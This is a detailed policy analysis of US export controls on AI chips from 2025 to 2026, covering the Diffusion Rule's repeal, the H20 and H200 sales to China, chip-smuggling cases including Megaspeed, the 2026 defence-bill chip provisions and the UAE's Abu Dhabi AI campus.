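The half-finished repeal also created an unintended gap. When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies operating abroad, as it applied to top-tier chips, into the section that set out the new worldwide requirement. After BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could buy these chips without a licence.

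The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. Its guidance confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, because it predated the rule that BIS had chosen not to enforce. Until further notice, legitimate data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered computers and other products containing the chips.

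Exporters may have shipped hundreds of thousands of chips in the meantime, according to an industry source quoted in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) suggested the gap could help explain a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Neither figure is firm evidence, because the first is one unnamed person's estimate and ordinary data centre construction would also raise Malaysia's imports.

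The gap did not extend to the Gulf, where every buyer, Chinese or not, still needed a licence. The guidance became more relevant to the UAE two months later, when BIS removed the country from group D:4.

### Deals, export packages and Pax Silica

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. It announced agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE during the president's tour in May 2025, and later signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea. A deal can fit a country's circumstances better than a cap that applies equally to Poland and Saudi Arabia. But the terms are often secret, so other governments cannot tell what they would have to offer to get the same terms.

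In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of complete AI systems. Groups of companies put together a package of chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for a foreign market. If the government selects a package, the companies can get help from diplomats and from federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank, but they must still obtain any required export licences. In February 2026 officials said that companies from partner countries could also contribute to the packages, which could suit G42 or Humain.

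The program addresses the Huawei argument more directly than looser licensing does. Huawei's strength abroad has been selling networks, equipment and financing together, and a country that lacks money or engineers gains little from permission to buy Nvidia chips. The Gulf states have both money and American partners, so the program probably matters more to poorer countries.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a group of countries that promise to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. Singapore, Israel, Qatar, the UAE and India had all been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, so the group includes as partners countries whose chip supplies the rule would have rationed.

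Membership does not give a country the right to buy chips, however. The November 2026 rule on remote access added a licence requirement for Singapore less than a year after Singapore signed.

### The draft that tied chips to investment

In early March 2026 Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a worldwide system to replace the Diffusion Rule. The draft would sort sales mainly by size. Buyers of up to about 1,000 GB300s would go through a simple review, and larger buyers would need clearance in advance. If one company wanted more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have to make security commitments and invest in AI in the United States.

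Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the simple review would have covered orders more than twice as large as those the Diffusion Rule exempted. The top threshold of 200,000 GB300s, or about 12 billion TPP, was 15 times the Diffusion Rule's allocation for a country. Few buyers outside China and the United States could afford that many chips, so the investment condition would have applied mainly to the Gulf. That condition followed the deals of May 2025, in which Gulf governments promised to invest in America.

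A general rule would have made these bargains more predictable. It would also have made it harder for countries that cannot match the Gulf's investments to buy many chips, and given the US government a financial reason to approve risky sales. The department said it was discussing how to formalise its Middle East agreements but would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called burdensome. On 13 March, about a week after the reports, it withdrew the draft from review by other agencies without explanation.

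Officials then turned to the narrower problem of China's remote access to computing power. *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, published by The Information in August 2026, reported plans for such a rule, which took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Concern grew over companies such as Megaspeed, a data centre operator in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). BIS attributed the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS itself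 issues and enforces.

This rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the press release. Morrison Foerster lists the control on model weights among the parts removed. BIS kept the exception that lets private manufacturers move AI chips between countries during production. The 2025 version of this exception excluded companies controlled by a foreign government, which seems to rule out GlobalFoundries. Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the new limit have 90 days to get a licence.

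None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster describes requires a buyer's government to invest in the United States. Only deals with particular countries still include that condition, and the UAE's deal is the largest of them.

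## Sales to China, smuggling and the export bills of 2026

The US government has used chip licences to secure investment promises in the Gulf, and has tried to use them to raise cash from sales to China. In 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell some AI chips to Chinese companies in return for a share of the proceeds, first 15 per cent and later 25, and his officials used the chips as leverage in trade talks. Meanwhile, prosecutors were charging people with smuggling similar chips into China. By December 2026 Congress was close to taking some of these decisions away from the president.

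### The H20 and the 15 per cent

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. Its TPP is 2,368, about 15 per cent of an H100's and just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed a licence. This low TPP makes it a poor chip for training large models. But the rule set no limit on memory, and the H20 reads data from its memory faster than an H100. That makes it a good chip for running large models, because a processor has to read a model's weights repeatedly as it produces text.

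In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because Chinese supercomputers might use the chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on inventory and orders. Three months later the government changed its mind. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the H20 a "negotiating chip".

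In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for permission to sell the chips there, and that AMD would do the same for a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had not published any regulation requiring it.

Such a regulation would have been hard to write lawfully, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. A voluntary payment might avoid both problems, but a company that can't sell without a licence has little choice about paying. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious companies to bring a lawsuit, but both wanted the sales.

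Nvidia and administration officials argued that Chinese companies would come to rely on American technology instead of Huawei's, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, opposed the sales. The Chinese government also seems to have expected the sales to create reliance, and to have wanted to avoid it. In late July it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and it then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million. Even if all of those sales were to China, the US government's share would have been $7.5 million.

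### The conditions for selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the United States received 25 per cent of the sales. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and more memory than either. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China. Days earlier, the White House had released a national security strategy that dropped Biden-era language casting China as a strategic threat, according to The Hill's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill*.

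The administration defended the sales by saying the chips were generations behind the latest technology (Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026)). The H200 was one generation behind the Blackwell family, including the GB300, which American companies were then installing. It was still more powerful than Huawei's leading chip of 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in the rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. It will consider a sale case by case if:

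- the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out
- total shipments of that model to China and Macau are no more than half of the shipments to customers in the United States
- the exports do not delay any US order or take foundry capacity from chips for US users
- an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States
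- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The TPP limit of 21,000 is about a third of a GB300's TPP. Because the model had to be on sale already, Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the A800 and the H20. The volume limit is looser than it looks because it appears to count every unit of a model the seller has ever shipped to US customers, who bought H200s in large numbers before the rule existed.

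A laboratory can verify that a chip is an H200, but not how the buyer will use it. BIS relies largely on promises about that use, because US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Dubai would still face a presumption of denial, even though US officials could probably inspect a site there more easily than one in Shanghai. The restriction denies Chinese companies the extra power and land that overseas data centres would give them.

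### A tariff to collect the 25 per cent

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips would normally go to an Asian customer without passing through the United States. The January rule requires them to go there for testing, which makes them imports. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. Chips for data centres and several other uses in the United States are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

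The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15 per cent arrangement, because Congress has given the president power over imports and a customs duty is not a licence fee. A challenger could still argue that it is in effect a tax on exports. The Supreme Court has read the constitutional ban on export taxes strictly, and in 1998 it struck down a harbour charge as applied to exported goods. The government could answer that the duty is payable on arrival, wherever the chip goes next. As with the H20, the companies best placed to sue want the trade to continue.

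A tariff also differs slightly from what Trump announced, because it takes a quarter of the declared import value, which may be less than the Chinese customer pays. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, so the scheme raises money only if the government refuses refunds, as it usually has with Trump's section 232 tariffs.

Gulf buyers avoid the tariff if their chips travel directly from Taiwan. They can also buy much newer models.

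### How many chips China took

In late January 2026 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s between them. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 6.3 billion, three times what the US had approved for a single Gulf company two months earlier.

Permission to buy did not quickly lead to deliveries. In late February Nvidia told investors that the US had licensed small amounts, that it had not yet earned any revenue from them, and that it did not know whether China would let any in. Lawfare describes China as both approving and limiting the imports.

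Both policies make sense for Beijing. Chinese AI developers are short of computing power and would like Nvidia's chips, but each one they buy is a lost order for a Chinese chipmaker, and a later American president could stop the supply. If Beijing keeps limiting imports for these reasons, the sales will not earn the United States much money or make China dependent on American chips.

### Estimates of smuggling

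Nobody counts smuggled chips, so estimates vary widely. In a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 reached China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They relied heavily on journalists' accounts of particular traders and deals, and had to judge how much of the trade those accounts missed.

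The Financial Times concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted processors had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. It relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews. Sales contracts don't prove that the processors were delivered, and a server that passes through two traders can appear in two contracts.

Criminal cases give figures for individual smuggling schemes. On the day of Trump's H200 decision, prosecutors announced a case against a network that they said had exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. Its law minister said the case involved about $390 million.

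The largest American case began in March 2026, when the Justice Department announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun over servers assembled in the United States (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) puts the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. A server with eight of these chips costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so that sum would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips. If even half of them reached China, Grunewald and Fist's lowest figure is much too low.

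David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced US AI technology had reached China. The evidence supports this if "vast quantities" means tens of thousands of chips or more. It doesn't show what share of China's computing power those chips provide, which is what matters for the AI race that worries Congress.

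Legal sales might reduce smuggling, because a company that can buy H200s openly has less reason to pay a smuggler for them. But smugglers would still have a market for Blackwell chips, which China can't buy legally.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model. The engineers had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips to train the model and planned to take it home when it was finished.

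In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Indonesia, where a Shanghai company was to use them. The deal appeared to be legal. The chips would have a combined TPP of roughly 92 million, more than seven times the level at which BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access now requires a licence.

Cases like these show why counts of smuggled chips understate China's access to computing power, and why the November rule applies to data centres everywhere, including the Gulf, rather than only in countries through which smugglers have moved chips. Unlike smuggling, though, renting leaves the US government a way to end the access, because the operator can cut off the customer.

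### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre operator suspected of selling such access, split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and quickly became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth and that US officials were investigating whether it was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion.

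On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) linked Megaspeed to the server case from March. The new indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors allege that he arranged shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. They say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw, an American who co-founded the company that made the servers, is awaiting trial. Shao and Chang, a Taiwanese citizen who was a sales manager there, are fugitives.

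AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer. It also reports an allegation that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. No court has yet tested these claims. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants and has denied wrongdoing.

The prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed US inspectors replica servers after the real ones had gone to China. If this is true, an inspector learns very little by counting servers in a data centre. Someone has to check that the machines work and are the ones the exporter shipped. Site visits by Nvidia would have the same weakness, as would any Gulf licence whose security conditions depend on occasional visits.

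### Nvidia's halt in South-East Asia

Nvidia halted chip shipments to South-East Asia a week after BIS's new licence requirements for the region took effect in November 2026, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

The halt may mean only that Nvidia was waiting for licences. It also affects ordinary companies that had ordered chips for their own use, and will push Chinese developers to look for computing power elsewhere. The Gulf is an obvious place to look because it will soon have some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. BIS had required licences there since 2023, so it has more experience checking Gulf buyers than South-East Asian ones.

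### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he told its chairman, Tim Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

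Huang's account of Megaspeed also changed within two days. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares his written statements. On 1 December he told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. For the Senate he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Proof of diversion would contradict the first statement but not the second, which is only about what Huang believed at the time.

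Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that China denies the accusation and Huang denies having shared sensitive information. The relationship matters for export compliance because Nvidia was supposed to check Megaspeed as it would any other customer, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia failed to do so.

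Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed both Nvidia and the government. In her opening statement, she accused Huang of lying to justify sales to China and of putting national security at risk for profit, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott, a Republican, criticized companies, asking whether the country could trust them with its most sensitive technology without constant oversight. He cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

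Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang said Nvidia did not know about the diversion, and that a Republican senator wanted the letters the Commerce Department had sent the company. Huang's defence fails if officials warned Nvidia about Megaspeed and it kept selling, but if they gave no warning, the Commerce Department has to explain why. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

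### The GAIN AI Act, which failed in 2025

Congress had tried to restrict the sales a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of the chips, supported it. Nvidia replied that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything.

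The final bill that December left out the proposal, as Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025) reported. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act survived in BIS's January rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But the rule relies on the exporter's own statement, which BIS can accept or reject. The act would have given American customers first claim on chips by law, and a president could not have waived that claim to get a trade deal. It might have blocked nearly all sales to China while chips were scarce, since American companies would have bought whatever Nvidia offered them, but it would have blocked very few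 once supply caught up with demand.

In December 2025, senators from both parties also proposed the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences to export advanced chips to China for 30 months (The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026)).

### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would limit the president's discretion more than the other two chip bills in the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. That version would have banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years and let Congress review sales of less advanced chips much as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

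Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced another version in April with Warren among the co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) covers buyers located in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The secretary of state could add other countries under a US arms embargo.

For these buyers, BIS would have to refuse a licence for any data centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same limit as in the January rule. The limit would drop to 4,800 for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could keep applying to sell the H200 but could not replace it with a new chip of similar power. The bill also covers chips with fast memory, so a future chip like the H20 would need a licence however low its TPP.

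Before licensing a weaker chip, BIS would have to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice, stating the buyer's name, the quantity and the conditions. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not help the Chinese military and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in installed computing power. The April text would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

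The April text gives Congress time to object to a sale, but Congress would have to pass a law to stop one. Even a formal power to disapprove might achieve little. Congress has had that power over arms sales for decades and has never stopped a sale with it. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them. The outright ban on the best chips would therefore constrain a president more than the review of less advanced ones.

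Negotiators have since shortened the ban, which would last 18 months under the December text, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote. Banks says in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the bill would reinforce Trump's own policy. This is true of Blackwell chips, which Trump has not let China buy. It is harder to reconcile with the H200, since the April text would cancel the licences granted under Trump's policy.

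### Tracking chips and blocking machines

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location and to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been moved without permission.

One method of checking a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Shanghai is about 6,400 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 64 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. A chip that answers in five milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometres from the server. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location, because networks are often slow for reasons other than distance.

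Location checks would be a good defence against the replica servers described in the Megaspeed indictment, because a replica has no working chip to respond. They would not prevent remote access, because a rented chip stays in its permitted location. Nvidia has objected to building controls into chips because outsiders might exploit them. The proposal has also caused difficulties for Nvidia in China, where regulators cited American calls for tracking when they questioned the company about the H20.

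The MATCH Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire said that negotiators had softened the bill, but that it would still ban US technology in several advanced tools that companies may now export to China. Because foreign toolmakers depend on American parts, this could stop some of their sales even if their own governments disagree. Industry and the White House had raised concerns about such limits by April, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). In July a Chinese embassy spokesman said the limits would damage global supply chains and serve nobody's interest (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

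The MATCH Act could do more over time than either of the chip bills. Stopping sales of finished chips gives China a reason to make its own, but it lacks the chipmaking machines that the MATCH Act would restrict.

### How far the defence bill has got

The House passed an earlier version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). That month Senate leaders planned to add the three chip bills to their own version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office. Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, gave his approval in the week of the Huang hearing.

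A senior House Republican released the final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December, and the House could vote within days. The Senate would then have to pass the bill and Trump sign it. The bill has more than 4,000 pages and covers forests and water projects as well as chips. To reject the chip provisions, a member would have to vote against the whole bill.

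The Star thought in January that Trump would probably veto the AI Overwatch Act if it reached him alone. A veto would be harder if the Act were part of a defence bill. He has vetoed a defence bill once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

### What the bills would change for the Gulf

The ban on the best chips would not apply to Emirati or Saudi companies. Neither country is under the kind of US arms embargo that would let the secretary of state add it to the ban's list of countries. The ban would cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai, but BIS already treats such subsidiaries as Chinese.

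The April text of the AI Overwatch Act would help American companies in the Gulf. A company that BIS designated as a "trusted United States person" could send chips without the usual licence to any country outside group D:5, except Hong Kong and Macau, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. It would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, meet security standards and undergo an audit or make an attestation every year.

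A trusted company could put up to half of its computing power in the UAE, compared with 7 per cent under the Diffusion Rule. Companies from China and the other listed countries could own no more than 10 per cent of a trusted company, but Gulf investors would face no such limit, so MGX's stakes in American AI companies would not disqualify those companies.

G42 and Humain could not use the exemption for chips they own themselves. The bill directs BIS to consider extending it to some allied countries, but defines these as the countries that were in country group A on 1 January 2026. The UAE joined that group in July, after the cutoff, and Saudi Arabia is not in it. The final text may differ on these points, as it does on the length of the ban.

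Two other provisions would affect Gulf buyers more directly. If the Chip Security Act keeps its original scope, chips in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh would need location checks whoever owned them. According to McGuire, the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. BIS already requires one for large Chinese users under its November rule, but it can change a rule without asking Congress, and in May 2025 the department used a press release to stop enforcing one. If the bill passed, a Gulf data centre operator hoping for a policy change that would let it serve Chinese customers would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

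## The UAE's AI campus and the agreement that supplies it

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. By December 2026 G42's data centre subsidiary had finished the buildings for the first 200 megawatts. To get American chips for the campus, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China, accept American security conditions and invest in data centres in the United States. This bargain began under President Biden, when US officials made G42 choose between its Chinese partners and American technology.

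### G42's Chinese partners

US intelligence agencies were wary of G42 well before it sought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, G42 had built its infrastructure with Huawei and other Chinese companies and worked closely with the Beijing Genomics Institute, a gene-sequencing company. The US government had blacklisted both Huawei and the Beijing Genomics Institute. G42 also owned shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had given up his US citizenship and once run an app that US intelligence agencies believed the Emirati government was using to spy on people.

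The New York Times reported in November 2023 that officials feared G42 would pass American technology and Americans' genetic data to China. This could happen without anyone smuggling a chip. For example, a Chinese partner could rent time on G42's computers, or its engineers could learn about the American machines in a data centre while servicing their own equipment there.

A more serious allegation became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on Biden-era intelligence about Chinese missiles. The Senate Democrats write that G42 provided "U.S. technology" that improved the missiles, but the headline of the article they cite refers to "UAE technology". If the headline is right, the episode is evidence that G42 helped China, but not that it leaked American secrets. No US agency has published the intelligence.

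BIS had considered putting G42 on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence for most American technology. A listing would have cut G42 off from Nvidia. In late 2023 G42 announced that it would sell its Chinese investments and switch to non-Chinese equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. It had sold its ByteDance shares by early 2024.

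Inspectors can check a data centre for Huawei equipment fairly easily. The investments were harder to trace because Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees Lunate, the company that reportedly took them over.

### Microsoft's investment and G42's promises

Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 on 16 April 2024, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (G42 and Microsoft, 2024) says the companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for software developers. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, had encouraged the deal. She told the New York Times that in emerging technology "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp".

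G42 made its security promises in an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the agreement is between G42 and Microsoft, and the two governments only advised on the text. *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in G42 for AI Advancements* (Tech Africa News, 2024) includes the companies' promise to comply with US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The companies have not published the agreement. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

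The US government was therefore relying on Microsoft to police G42. Microsoft's engineers worked with G42 and could notice misuse sooner than a visiting inspector. But Microsoft also owned part of G42 and wanted to sell it more cloud services, so it had reasons to overlook a small breach. The government's own sanction, refusing the next export licence, would have hurt Microsoft too.

The arrangement did lead to chip sales. Microsoft says its early licences let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, in the UAE. Measured by TPP, that equals about 6,800 H100s. Microsoft operated these chips itself. When Biden left office, it was still undecided whether G42 could buy large numbers of its own.

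### The May 2025 framework

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. It was to cover 10 square miles, and the governments called it the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described a larger American role, in which American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services throughout the region.

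Neither announcement gave the number of chips. Reuters had reported a day earlier that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country. The Senate Democrats say the plan covered five years, which would total 2.5 million chips. In July 2026, Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* still described the quota as "reportedly" allowed under the agreement.

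The official text reserves the campus's computing power for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. If G42 was to have a fifth of the chips, it presumably counted as an approved provider through its cloud subsidiary, Core42. The two governments also promised to improve "know-your-customer" checks, which require a provider to find out who its customers are and who owns them. These checks matter most for G42's share, because companies such as Microsoft and Oracle already answer to US regulators for the customers they accept.

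The framework also included the UAE's promise to match the campus with data centres in the United States, which Peng Xiao repeated in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* after the chip approvals of November 2025. G42 had made a small start before the framework. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* lists a 10-megawatt Core42 data centre in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State. The New York campus might pass 200 megawatts in 2026, which would be enough to match the first phase in Abu Dhabi by itself. The UAE will probably count MGX's stakes in companies such as Aligned towards the other 4,800 megawatts, but the governments have not published a list of what qualifies.

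Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, is the first part of the campus. G42 announced it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank a week after the presidents' ceremony. G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to run it. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost at $30 billion, about a fifth below Epoch AI's estimate, though the two figures may not cover the same equipment.

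### How many chips the campus could hold

The table below estimates how many GB300 chips the campus could power, using the rough figure of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts and TrendForce's higher figure of 50,000.

| Part of the campus | Power | At 35,000 per 100 MW | At 50,000 per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 350,000 | 500,000 |
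| Whole campus | 5 GW | 1.75 million | 2.5 million |

At the higher figure, the campus would hold exactly as many chips as the UAE could import in five years under the reported quota. The negotiators may have calculated one number from the other. In practice the campus will hold fewer chips, because each new Nvidia generation uses more power per chip, but the chips will be faster.

Even 1.75 million GB300s would have more than 130 times the TPP of the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for a country.

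Few American projects are planned on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI's first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, and in September 2025 the company put the planned capacity of all its American Stargate sites at nearly 7 gigawatts. Meta has said that its Hyperion site in Louisiana could eventually reach 5 gigawatts. If all these projects are finished, the Abu Dhabi campus will have as much computing power as the largest American site, but only a small fraction as much as the United States as a whole.

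Four of Reuters' sources said in September 2026 that the UAE would probably spread the campus over several locations because of Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres, though the first phase would stay at the current site. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

### What American companies wanted

US technology companies needed sites with enough electricity to run their chips. A large data centre in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, and gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it had no powered buildings to put them in. Abu Dhabi's government wants the data centre and also controls the land, the gas and the electricity company.

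The campus will test even the UAE's power supply. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimated that at full capacity it would use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand. The UAE's four nuclear reactors produce roughly that much, but they already have customers. The governments plan to use nuclear, solar and gas power, so most of the supply for the later phases will have to come from new plants or from gas that Abu Dhabi could otherwise sell.

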